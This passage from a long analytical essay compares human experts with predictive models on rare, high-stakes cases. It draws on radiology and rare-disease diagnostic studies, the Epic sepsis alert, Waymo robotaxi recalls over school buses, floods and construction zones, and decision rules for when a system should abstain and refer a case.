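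Some judges therefore seem to notice rare, decisive facts that the model leaves out, but giving every judge the same freedom to override it adds more errors than it removes. A court could limit that freedom to judges with good records. Choosing people this way is much harder for rare cases, because their records are too short. If a doctor's overrides are right 60 per cent of the time, a study would need about 190 of them to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the doctor does better than a coin flip. A doctor who overrules a model on a rare disease twice a year would take about 95 years to make that many.

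The bail results are also limited evidence about rare cases. The judges all worked in one US city, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, and most bail decisions are presumably routine. A judge whose overrides are poor for ordinary defendants might still decide well about an unusual one.

Judges also respond to pressures unrelated to what they know about a defendant. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal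 cases, perhaps because a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who expects more blame for a mistake made against the algorithm's advice may follow that advice even after noticing a good reason not to.

### Radiologists and algorithms on 79 conditions

Chest X-rays allow a more direct test, because the same image can show both common and rare conditions. In *Comparative Advantage of Humans versus AI in the Long Tail*, Agarwal, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked whether radiologists have an advantage over AI on the rarer ones. They used 227 radiologists' readings of 324 cases from Stanford's hospital. Each radiologist read an average of 46 cases without help from AI and estimated the probability of each of 79 conditions.

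The study compared them with two systems. CheXpert is a conventional classifier, trained on 224,316 X-rays with labels for the 12 conditions it can assess. CheXzero learned from more than 377,000 X-rays and radiologists' reports on them, without structured labels. It assesses a condition by comparing how well the image matches two descriptions, one with the condition present and one with it absent. It can therefore assess conditions that nobody has labelled.

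The measure was concordance with a panel of specialists in chest radiology. Concordance is calculated over pairs of cases to which the panel gave different average probabilities of a condition. It is the share of these pairs that a radiologist or system ranks in the same order as the panel, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5.

Across the 79 conditions, radiologists averaged 0.58 and CheXzero averaged 0.67. CheXpert averaged 0.72 on its 12 conditions, but these account for less than 60 per cent of positive findings. If it is given a score of 0.5 for each of the other 67, its average across all 79 falls below 0.54.

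Agarwal and colleagues also divided CheXpert's 12 conditions into three groups of four by frequency: below 2 per cent, from 2 to 5.5 per cent, and above 5.5 per cent. Radiologists did modestly better on more frequent conditions. CheXpert improved much more, mainly between the rarest group and the middle one. CheXzero's results depended less on frequency, and it beat the radiologists in all three groups. This counts against the idea that people keep an advantage on rare conditions. It also weakens the second premise of the argument for distrust, because rarity affected a system that learned from ordinary reports less than one that needed labels.

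The averages make the result look more decisive than it is. The study treated the panel's opinion as the right answer, so a radiologist who correctly disagreed with the panel lost marks. For 45 of the 79 conditions, the panel did not think any of the 324 cases was more likely than not to show the condition. For those conditions, concordance mostly measures agreement about which of two probably unaffected patients looks slightly more suspicious, rather than the ability to find the patient who is ill.

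Counting ties as half may also have lowered the radiologists' scores. A person can reasonably give a rare condition a probability of zero in most cases, whereas an algorithm usually gives every image a slightly different score. If the panel's averages all differed, a radiologist who gave zero to the 90 least suspicious of 100 cases and ranked the other ten perfectly would score about 0.60. It is unclear how much of the gap this explains. Agarwal and colleagues also measured how far each probability was from the panel's, and some of their conclusions changed. They prefer concordance because, when a disease is rare, almost any low guess looks accurate on the other measure.

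Ranking cases is also easier than deciding them. CheXzero's output is not a probability, so a hospital would still have to choose a cut-off for each condition. Agarwal and colleagues warn that choosing one is particularly hard for rare conditions.

### Fifty difficult images

In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) found that people did much better than models on a different task. They gave 50 difficult images (24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays) to four radiologists, four trainees and five general-purpose models. Each person and model had to name the most specific diagnosis from a single image, without a medical history or a list of options. Exact answers earned one point, and partly correct answers earned half a point.

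The radiologists scored 83 per cent and the trainees 45 per cent. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30 per cent, and the others scored between 1 and 29 per cent. More reasoning hardly helped. In a separate test, GPT-5 scored 25 per cent at its lowest reasoning setting and 26 per cent at its highest, which took six times as long.

Newer models soon did better. In November 2025, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, reported results for Google's new model on the same 50 images. It scored 51 per cent (25.5 points out of 50) in one run through the web interface. In three runs through the programming interface, at a high reasoning setting, it averaged 57 per cent (29.5, 26 and 30 points).

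It is less certain that Gemini 3.0 Pro surpassed the trainees. The original paper gives the trainees' overall score as 45 per cent, but its breakdown shows 57 per cent on CT, 58 per cent on MRI and 53 per cent on X-rays. Weighted by the number of images, these average about 56 per cent. If the breakdown is right, the model only matched the trainees. The radiologists are well ahead on either calculation.

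The choice of images probably favoured the radiologists taking the exam. Two other radiologists chose only cases that both had encountered in the previous five years and that had one unambiguous diagnosis, so conditions that specialists tend to miss or dispute were unlikely to appear. The exam also tests difficulty more than rarity. For example, one image that GPT-5 misread and Gemini 3.0 Pro diagnosed correctly showed acute appendicitis, which is common.

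The exact scores are uncertain because the exam had so few images and only four radiologists took it, but a gap of more than 50 points between radiologists and GPT-5 is too large to be luck. We can't infer much from that gap about the models of 2026, because the best score by a model rose from 30 to 57 per cent between August and November 2025. Datta and colleagues planned a larger second version of the exam.

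### Doctors assisted by a rare-disease model

Results differ on written cases, partly because doctors without help do so badly on them. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* that patients with a rare disease wait an average of 6.2 years for a confirmed diagnosis. The researchers developed RaDaR, a language model with 32 billion parameters that suggests possible diagnoses from a patient's notes.

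A randomised trial tested RaDaR with 84 physicians, 76 of whom finished. Each physician diagnosed five rare-disease cases from written notes, first unaided and then with help. The control group could search the internet but not use language models. The other group could use the internet and RaDaR. Unaided, the two groups were right on 11.5 and 13.3 per cent of cases. With help, the control group reached 28.00 per cent and the RaDaR group 49.44 per cent, a difference of 21.44 percentage points (95 per cent interval 11.2 to 31.7). The two groups took about the same time.

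More physicians seem to have dropped out of the RaDaR group than out of the control group, and the analysis excluded them. If each group began with the planned 42 physicians, six left the RaDaR group and two left the control group. Counting all eight as wrong on every case would reduce the difference to about 16 points, which is still large.

In the trial, physicians in the RaDaR group were highly confident in 65.9 per cent of their wrong answers, compared with 27.1 per cent in the control group. That is about 33 confident errors per 100 cases with RaDaR and 20 without, even though RaDaR reduced total errors. Confident errors are dangerous because a confident doctor is less likely to order another test or ask a colleague.

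All 50 cases in the trial came from one hospital, and every patient had a rare disease. A tool that always suggested rare diseases would not be penalised for it in such a test, but in an ordinary clinic it could lead to unnecessary investigations for many healthy people. The trial also can't show whether RaDaR helps more than a general-purpose language model would, because the control group didn't have one.

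Unlike the formulas that Meehl studied, a language model can use facts in a patient's notes that nobody chose as inputs in advance. Some of these are rare facts that should change a prediction, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. At one hospital, RaDaR's five suggestions included the right diagnosis for 66.9 per cent of patients when it had their full notes, but for only 35.1 per cent when it had a standardised list of symptoms.

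Synthetic cases helped too. The developers generated them from reference databases of disease symptoms, so these cases added information that the recorded cases lacked. In a smaller version of the model, they raised accuracy by 7.3 points on diseases with no real training cases. But nearly 2,000 rare diseases were still missing from the training data because the databases did not describe their symptoms.

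### From the first visit to the prognosis

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) included patients without rare diseases in their study, *RareLens*. Their system, also called RareLens, collects answers from a panel of language models and combines them with a trained program. They tested it on 371 cases of rare disease and 916 others, alongside 23 physicians from ten hospitals. For each case, one physician worked alone and another could consult RareLens after forming a first impression.

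A rare case counted as a success only if it passed five stages: recognising the risk, listing the right diagnosis among five at the first visit, ranking it first at follow-up, proposing a suitable treatment, and predicting at least one aspect of the outcome. RareLens alone succeeded in 21.3 per cent of cases, physicians with RareLens in 10.0 per cent, and physicians alone in 0.8 per cent. These figures are low partly because failing any one stage failed the whole case. Someone with a 75 per cent chance of passing each stage would pass all five only 24 per cent of the time.

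Much of the difference arose at the start. Physicians alone recognised 37 per cent of the rare cases as high-risk, physicians with RareLens 57 per cent, and RareLens alone 78 per cent. But RareLens also raised more false alarms than physicians alone. Overall accuracy at this stage was between 76.4 and 82.9 per cent for all three, which, combined with the detection rates, implies that RareLens wrongly flagged at least 15 per cent of the other patients and physicians alone at most 8 per cent.

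Part of RareLens's lead may therefore reflect a lower threshold rather than better judgement. False alarms would also matter more in an ordinary clinic. Rare diseases made up 29 per cent of the test cases, but if only one patient in 20 had one, at least 78 per cent of its alarms would be false. The improvement among assisted physicians is more convincing, because they detected more rare cases with almost no change in false alarms.

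Assisted physicians still did worse than RareLens alone, which resembles the bail result. Xi Chen and colleagues suggest that physicians distrusted surprising advice or held on to their first impressions, though they did not measure the cause. They also cite a review of 106 studies, in which people working with AI were on average less accurate than whichever of the two did better alone. Physicians would have scored higher in this test by following the system every time, but Recht warns that too much deference erodes expertise, which a hospital would need when the system failed.

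### Why the results differ

| Study | People | Task | Right answer | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | 227 radiologists | Rank X-rays for 79 listed conditions | A panel's average opinion | CheXzero |
| Datta and colleagues | 4 radiologists | Name a diagnosis from one image | A diagnosis two radiologists thought unambiguous | Radiologists |
| Haichao Chen and colleagues | 76 physicians | Diagnose rare diseases from notes | Confirmed diagnosis | Physicians with RaDaR |
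| Xi Chen and colleagues | 23 physicians | Recognise and manage rare diseases from notes | Recorded diagnosis and outcome | RareLens alone |

The people in these studies differed widely in how well their expertise suited the task. The physicians reading notes had to consider thousands of possible diseases, most of which they had probably never seen, so a language model that has processed descriptions of most of those diseases has an advantage. The radiologists in Datta and colleagues' exam read images that other radiologists had chosen because an expert could recognise them. A specialist in the right rare disease might have done far better than the physicians in the RaDaR trial, but many patients reach such a specialist years late or never.

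The systems differed too. CheXzero's developers trained it specifically on chest X-rays, while the chatbots in the radiology exam were general-purpose models that had to interpret several kinds of scan. Language models also seem to have been better at interpreting written descriptions of findings than at detecting the findings in images, at least in 2025. In the written cases, a doctor had already examined the patient and decided what was worth recording.

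None of the four studies really tests the broken-leg argument, which depends on what a person can find out beyond the record. The radiologists could not ask for another view, and the physicians could not examine the patient or ask a relative when the symptoms began. The bail study comes closer because judges can see defendants in court. Most of its judges used their discretion badly. Nobody has run an equivalent test for rare diseases in which doctors are free to investigate real patients. For a disease that affects one patient in 1,000, following 100 cases from the first visit would mean enrolling about 100,000 patients.

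## Failures in real use

Systems trained to minimise prediction error already influence many high-stakes decisions, and some of the evidence about them comes from decisions that went wrong. If the argument for distrust is right, we should expect failures caused by poor labels, neglect of rare cases, a mismatch with the client's aims, or a lack of warning. Five cases from medicine, driving and education only partly fit that expectation.

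### A sepsis alert in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment can save the patient. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software, released a model that predicts sepsis from patients' records. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates the score throughout the stay. When the score passes the hospital's cut-off, staff receive an alert and decide whether to examine, test or treat the patient.

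Hundreds of US hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model, and independent researchers then found that it often ranked patients poorly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found that several of Epic's models had lower and more variable AUCs in real use than the company had reported.

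*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests some reasons for these failures. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, but a doctor who has ordered antibiotics probably already suspects an infection. Researchers had compared the model's scores with labels that did not follow clinical criteria. The model also transferred badly from one hospital to another.

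Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Epic says 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. For each health system, they chose the cut-off that caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases. The table shows the results for the second version.

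| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Genuine alarms | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site. The first had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and only 7 to 14 per cent of its alarms were genuine. But at Michigan, even the second version would have flagged about 5,300 visits without sepsis to catch about 800 with it. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alarms were genuine than at Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

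The last column covers patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the model's scores for these patients, so Wong and colleagues excluded them. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42 per cent of the sepsis cases at Michigan, rather than 60 per cent.

These results also depend on what counts as sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system without showing anyone the scores. The model's AUC was 0.89 under a definition common in research, which they had used to train it (5,832 cases), 0.94 under the definition behind US hospital quality reports (2,366 cases), and 0.85 under one designed for public-health surveillance (3,881 cases).

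The overall figures also overstate how well the system performed on emergency patients who were admitted. About two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted, and only 0.3 per cent of these visits involved sepsis under the research definition. Among emergency patients who were admitted, 10 per cent had sepsis and the AUC was 0.75. Doctors probably need more help with the admitted patients than with those sent home.

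The research definition counts a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so untreated sepsis counts as no sepsis. An alert can also prompt a doctor to place those orders, which helps create the label that confirms the alert. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that sepsis rates did not change noticeably when hospitals switched to the second version. That is only partly reassuring, because the same hospitals had already been getting alerts from the first version. In the silent test by Dutta and colleagues, alerts are less likely to have influenced the labels.

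Problems with the labels and differences between hospitals explain more of this case than a shortage of examples does. Dutta and colleagues trained their copy on about 250,000 visits, which would include some 7,000 cases if sepsis was as common then as in the test. Sepsis is still uncommon enough that false alarms outnumber genuine ones, by almost seven to one at Michigan. That ratio would not be a failure if each alarm led to a quick check and early detection often saved lives, but neither study measured whether the alerts saved lives.

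### The curse of rarity in driving

The shortage of examples is more severe in driving. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that dangerous events are so rare, and can happen in so many ways, that most driving data contain very little information about them. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and Feng (2022) put the rate of fatal events for human drivers at about one per 100 million miles.

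Their mathematical argument concerns how well a batch of training examples estimates the right adjustment to a model's parameters. Suppose that only a share s of the examples are safety-critical, and that the adjustments from all the others average out to nothing. Define the rarity of critical events as r = −log₁₀ s, so that r is 6 when one example in a million is critical. If the adjustments from ordinary and critical examples are also equally large on average, then

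variance of the estimate from all examples ≥ 10ʳ × variance of the estimate when only critical examples count.

With r at 6, the ordinary examples multiply the estimate's variance by at least a million. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so a developer would need at least a million times as many to compensate.

Liu and Feng say that the assumption that ordinary and critical examples produce adjustments of equal size is most plausible at the start of training. Later, ordinary examples produce smaller adjustments. If these were a hundredth as large as the critical ones, the variance would be about 100 times as high, instead of a million times. The noise would be much easier to handle, but the critical examples would be just as scarce. A better driver also has fewer close calls, which leaves less data for further improvement.

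They propose three remedies: training on more data from rare events, building models that can reason about unfamiliar situations, and making dangerous situations less frequent. According to the earlier version, the first remedy requires records of near misses as well as crashes, so that a model can learn how to avoid a crash.

Liu and Feng wrote in 2024 that no commercially available car could drive itself without human supervision, even within a limited area. By May 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo was providing more than half a million trips a week, according to its statement in IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* The curse of rarity has therefore not prevented large-scale use. Waymo's recalls give some idea of which unusual situations still cause problems.

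### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. Waymo's software predicts what other road users intend to do and uses those predictions to decide whether the car should wait or move. From September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on while children could still have been crossing.

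Waymo explains the failure in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Its cars had long had a feature to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the system sometimes treated a waiting car as being in the bus's way and prioritised moving aside over staying still.

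Waymo's monitoring recorded an incident on 22 September, and its engineers traced the cause in October after noticing an increase in similar incidents. The regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo identified 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* describes a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas, that listed 19 incidents.

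Waymo updated the software between 5 and 17 November and then formally recalled 3,067 vehicles. It had written to the Austin district about updates on 5 November, but five of the 19 incidents happened after that letter. Some of the cars involved in those five may not yet have received the update.

Incidents continued in 2026, and one had a different cause, a person's wrong answer to a car's request for help. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, describes an empty Waymo car that correctly stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The software prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended.

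In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents in its earlier investigation had occurred after the update. The new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Opening it does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

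"A majority" is hard to interpret without dates and numbers. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished the update, and the inquiry opened almost 12 months after that. If the regulator counted incidents over that whole period, there would be more after the update than before it even if the update had cut the monthly rate by three-quarters. Growth in the number of trips would also raise the later total.

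Rarity is a poor explanation for this case, because school buses stop on ordinary streets every school day and the cars had the relevant feature before August without this fault. A change in one predictive component interacted badly with an existing priority, and a human later made a mistake. Waymo does not explain how it built either component, so it is unclear how much of the fault came from training. Everyone agrees that the car should have waited, so the case involves no dispute about values.

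### Flooded roads and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, approached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but only slowed the car. The car drove in, and the water swept it into a creek (SFist, *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall*, 2026).

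The company recalled 3,791 vehicles. While it developed a permanent remedy, it kept its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This is a version of Liu and Feng's third proposal, because it makes the dangerous situation less frequent without training the model to handle it.

The fault seems to lie in how the car responded to the prediction. SFist adds that earlier versions sometimes stopped in traffic for small puddles, and suggests that later versions over-corrected. If so, the problem resembles a badly chosen threshold for stopping. If driving into deep water does 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop, the car should stop whenever the probability of deep water is above about 0.1 per cent. Waymo has not published the probabilities its software used or how it weighed the harms,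 so this diagnosis is tentative. But better training on images of floods would not have helped much if the software had already recognised the danger.

Recognition was a larger part of the problem at freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo attributes those events to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving other freeway hazards too much priority, or both.

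Waymo restricted freeway driving again and later recalled 3,871 vehicles. A software update in June improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, changed the priority of those zones relative to other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help.

This case fits the argument for distrust better than the other driving cases do. Construction zones are common, but their layouts vary widely, so any one arrangement of cones and signs may be new to the model. The recall report does not describe the training data, so it does not show that neglect of rare layouts caused the failure.

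The dates also show how errors can cluster. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a layout of cones that confuses one car is likely to confuse others, whereas one human driver may correctly read a layout that another misreads. Seven entries in a day may therefore not reflect seven separate problems. Similarly, a thousand successful test trips past one set of cones are weak evidence of how the cars will respond to another.

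### A student refused by 20 colleges

Adam Wespiser describes a much smaller case in a personal account. He led the development of a tool that predicted a student's chance of admission to each college from grades, test scores and demographic information. Counsellors used the predictions to build a list that mixed ambitious choices with safer ones. In spring 2019 a parent called the company because their child had applied to 20 colleges, partly on the tool's advice, and all of them had rejected the child.

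The developers had tested the model against known admissions decisions and reported its average absolute error. That measure does not show how errors combine for one applicant. Suppose an applicant has a predicted 90 per cent chance of admission at each of five colleges, 50 per cent at each of eight and 10 per cent at each of seven. If those figures were right and the decisions independent, the chance of 20 refusals would be about one in 54 million. But a fact the model left out, such as a serious disciplinary record, could lower the applicant's chances at every college. If such records are rare, these errors would have little effect on the average.

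Wespiser guesses that this student had an unusual profile, perhaps because of a change of school or a disciplinary issue. A poor essay or a bad reference could have had the same effect. The company refunded the money but never introduced a way to exclude students whom the model did not suit. The evidence for this case is the weakest of the five, but if Wespiser's guess is right, it is the clearest example of failure through rarity.

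### Good records and missing denominators

Lists of failures leave out the occasions when a system worked. To calculate a failure rate, we need to know how many times the failure could have happened, and most of these reports don't include that number.

| Case | Number reported | Number needed for a failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis model | 7,401 cases in 227,091 visits | Available, except for untreated sepsis |
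| School buses | 12 citations, or 19 incidents in one district | Times a Waymo car met a stopped school bus |
| Flooded roads | 1 car swept away | Times a car met a flooded lane |
| Construction zones | At least 13 entries | Times a car met a closed lane or ramp |
| College admissions | 1 student | Students who followed the tool's advice |

Total trips are a poor substitute for the number of cars that reached a closed freeway lane. Half a million trips a week is about 71,000 a day, so seven cars entering construction zones on 18 May would be roughly one in 10,000 trips. But most trips go nowhere near a closed freeway lane. If 200 cars reached such lanes that day, 3.5 per cent of them failed, and if 20,000 did, 0.035 per cent failed. A passenger may care most about the failure rate over all trips, while a construction worker cares about the rate among cars that reach closed lanes.

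The failure counts are unreliable too. Waymo's 12 citations and Austin's 19 incidents measure different things. A citation also requires someone to report the car and an officer to act. Some school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, so their districts can document violations that would otherwise go unnoticed. Nobody has a comparable record of patients whose sepsis both the model and the doctors missed. A field may therefore seem to have more failures because people look for them more carefully.

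Waymo's overall safety record may still be good. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company's claim that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. If that is even roughly right, replacing these cars with human drivers would injure more pedestrians. The claim is compatible with the recall, because a car can crash less often in general and still be worse than a person at waiting for a stopped school bus.

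Independent evidence supports the same conclusion. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, compared records of 2,100 crashes involving automated or partly automated vehicles with 35,113 involving human-driven ones. They concluded that vehicles with automated driving systems were generally less likely to crash in most similar situations. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* notes that they found exceptions at dawn or dusk and when turning. But crash records alone don't show how many miles each kind of vehicle drove without crashing. The data are also too old to describe Waymo's current fleet.

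Deaths are even harder to compare because they are so rare. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars do no worse than one death per 100 million miles. If Waymo's trips averaged five miles, the company would need more than two years to drive that far at half a million trips a week. It would change its software many times over that period, and an update can introduce a fault that earlier miles could not have revealed, as happened with the August 2025 release.

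### Causes, warnings and comparisons

In these cases the prediction was often only part of the problem. The software recognised the flood but did not stop the car, and it sent a query about the school bus but received a wrong answer. This counts against a simple version of the fourth premise, that nobody can tell in advance which cases will go wrong, because sometimes a system does give a warning and the failure lies in the response to it.

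Asking humans for help can fail when too many requests arrive at once, even if each one is sensible. During power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars reached intersections without working traffic signals and asked remote staff to confirm how to proceed. According to SFist, Waymo said the simultaneous requests overwhelmed the staff, leaving cars stalled in traffic.

The remedies were also more varied than the argument for distrust suggests. Epic let hospitals fit its model to their own patients. Waymo changed how its cars prioritise between hazards, restricted where they could drive and gave remote staff a larger role. None of these changes required a new theory of learning, but it is uncertain whether they are enough, especially in the school bus cases, which the regulator is still investigating.

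These failures cannot show that minimising average error caused them. A system built from hand-written rules could also have ranked hazards badly or moved aside for a bus, and only a comparison with a system trained differently could isolate the effect of training. The failures also do not show that people would have done better. In the Austin incident of 12 January, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before deciding on the recall, but the recall report omits the figures.

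## Knowing when not to decide

A system does not have to be good at rare cases if it can recognise them and pass them to someone who is. Waymo's cars did something similar when they sent remote staff questions about a school bus or a dead traffic signal. But if the fourth premise is true, and nobody can tell in advance which cases will go wrong, a system can't identify the cases it should pass on.

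### Chow's rule

The standard rule for abstention comes from C. K. Chow, whose paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) relates how often a system makes errors to how often it declines to answer. Suppose an error costs 100 and a referral costs 5. If the system's best answer has a probability p of being right, giving that answer costs 100 × (1 − p) on average. Answering is cheaper than referring only when the chance of error is below 5 per cent. In general, the system should refer a case when

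1 − p ≥ (cost of a referral) / (cost of an error).

In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the referral cost in the rule can vary from case to case. For example, a hospital could set a higher cost at night, when a specialist has to travel in.

The rule does not need exact probabilities. If a referral is a fifth as bad as an error, the decision depends only on whether p is above 80 per cent. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that 88 and 96 per cent lead to the same decision. A badly calibrated system can therefore still abstain correctly, as long as its estimates of p fall on the correct side of the threshold.

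When false alarms and misses carry different losses, the rule produces two thresholds. Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 99 for a miss and 0.5 for a referral. The system should treat patients whose risk is above 50 per cent, send home those whose risk is below about 0.5 per cent, and refer everyone in between.

### When the stated chance of error is wrong

Chow assumed that the probabilities were known, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that in real problems they usually are not. Suppose a system gives a rare case a 3 per cent chance of error when the true chance is 30 per cent. Because 3 per cent is below the 5 per cent threshold for referral, the system answers, and the average loss is 30 instead of the 5 for a referral. The reverse mistake does much less harm, since referring a case whose true chance of error is 3 per cent adds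 only 2 to the average loss.

A system can be well calibrated overall and still fail to identify the rare cases it should refer. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 cases a 3 per cent chance of error and gets 30 wrong, as predicted. Ten of the cases might be of a rare type and account for three of the errors. Referring those ten would reduce the total cost from 3,000 to 2,750, but the system gives them the same 3 per cent as the rest.

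*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A hospital might require 99 per cent confidence before it accepts "normal" and 95 per cent for any other answer. This works if the system is overconfident about everything it calls normal. If only ten answers are overconfident among hundreds of sound ones, the higher threshold also rejects many of the sound answers.

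Whether confidence is a useful guide depends on why the system might be wrong. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes rejecting a case because it is ambiguous from rejecting it because it is novel. A case is ambiguous if the evidence fits more than one answer. If the training data contain many similar cases with different labels, the model will learn a middling probability, and under Chow's rule the system will refer the case. A case is novel if it falls where there was "little or no training data" (*Classification with Reject Option*, 2025). The model then extrapolates from other kinds of case, and its probability may be very high. Training corrects overconfidence only when examples contradict it, so confidence is least reliable where examples are scarcest.

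### Abstention and gaps between groups

Abstention can also help common groups more than rare ones. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained standard networks on five datasets and let them abstain when their confidence fell below a threshold. Average accuracy rose on all five as abstentions increased. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, answering only the more confident half of the cases raised accuracy from 77 to 95 per cent for the second-worst group but only from 65 to 75 per cent for the worst. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell.

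In another dataset, the task was to detect fluid around the lung on chest X-rays. A model can learn to detect the chest drain instead of the condition, as the pneumothorax model did. Abstaining more often did little to improve accuracy for the worst group in this dataset, and sometimes lowered it.

Jones and colleagues explain these results using the margin, which is the model's confidence in an answer, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Abstaining removes the cases with margins near zero. This tends to remove errors at a higher rate than correct answers if most of a group's margins are positive, and at a lower rate if most are negative. The table shows three invented groups whose margins follow bell curves of equal width. The system answers yes-or-no questions, and only when its stated confidence is above 88 per cent.

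| Group | Accuracy on all cases | Share answered | Accuracy on those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| Less common | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| Rare | 31% | 38% | 18% |

Abstention still reduces the number of wrong answers in the rare group, from 69 to 31 per 100 cases, because the system answers fewer of them. If a competent doctor handles the cases it declines, patients in that group are better off. The danger is that a doctor who has learned that confident answers are 96 per cent reliable will trust them in the rare group too, where four in five are wrong.

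When Jones and colleagues used a training method that gave the groups similar accuracy before any abstention, abstention improved results for every group. The method requires a record of which group each training example belongs to, and no such record exists for hidden subgroups.

### Calibration in many groups at once

Multicalibration is stricter than ordinary calibration because it requires stated probabilities to match observed frequencies within every group on a long list, including overlapping groups such as women, people over 80, and women over 80. A program searches for a group and a range of probabilities where the average prediction differs from the observed frequency by more than a set tolerance. It shifts those predictions by the difference and searches again. Each shift lowers the average squared error, so the process must eventually end.

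Applying the same correction to every case may not be enough. In *Chinese Decision*, Yan and Guo (2026) adjusted the confidence of language models that give a probability for each of several possible answers. They used one number for each model, called a temperature, which makes all its probabilities more or less extreme. This lowered the calibration error over all test questions combined but raised it in some subject areas.

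A small group of cases can often reveal that a system's true chance of error is 30 per cent when its stated chance is 3 per cent. In ten cases of the rare type, there is an 85 per cent chance of finding two or more errors if the true rate is 30 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent if the stated rate is right. But somebody has to know which ten cases belong together. A program that searches 1,000 groups of ten will find two or more errors in about 35 of them even if the stated rate of 3 per cent is right for every group, and correcting those 35 would make the system worse.

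### A few grave decisions

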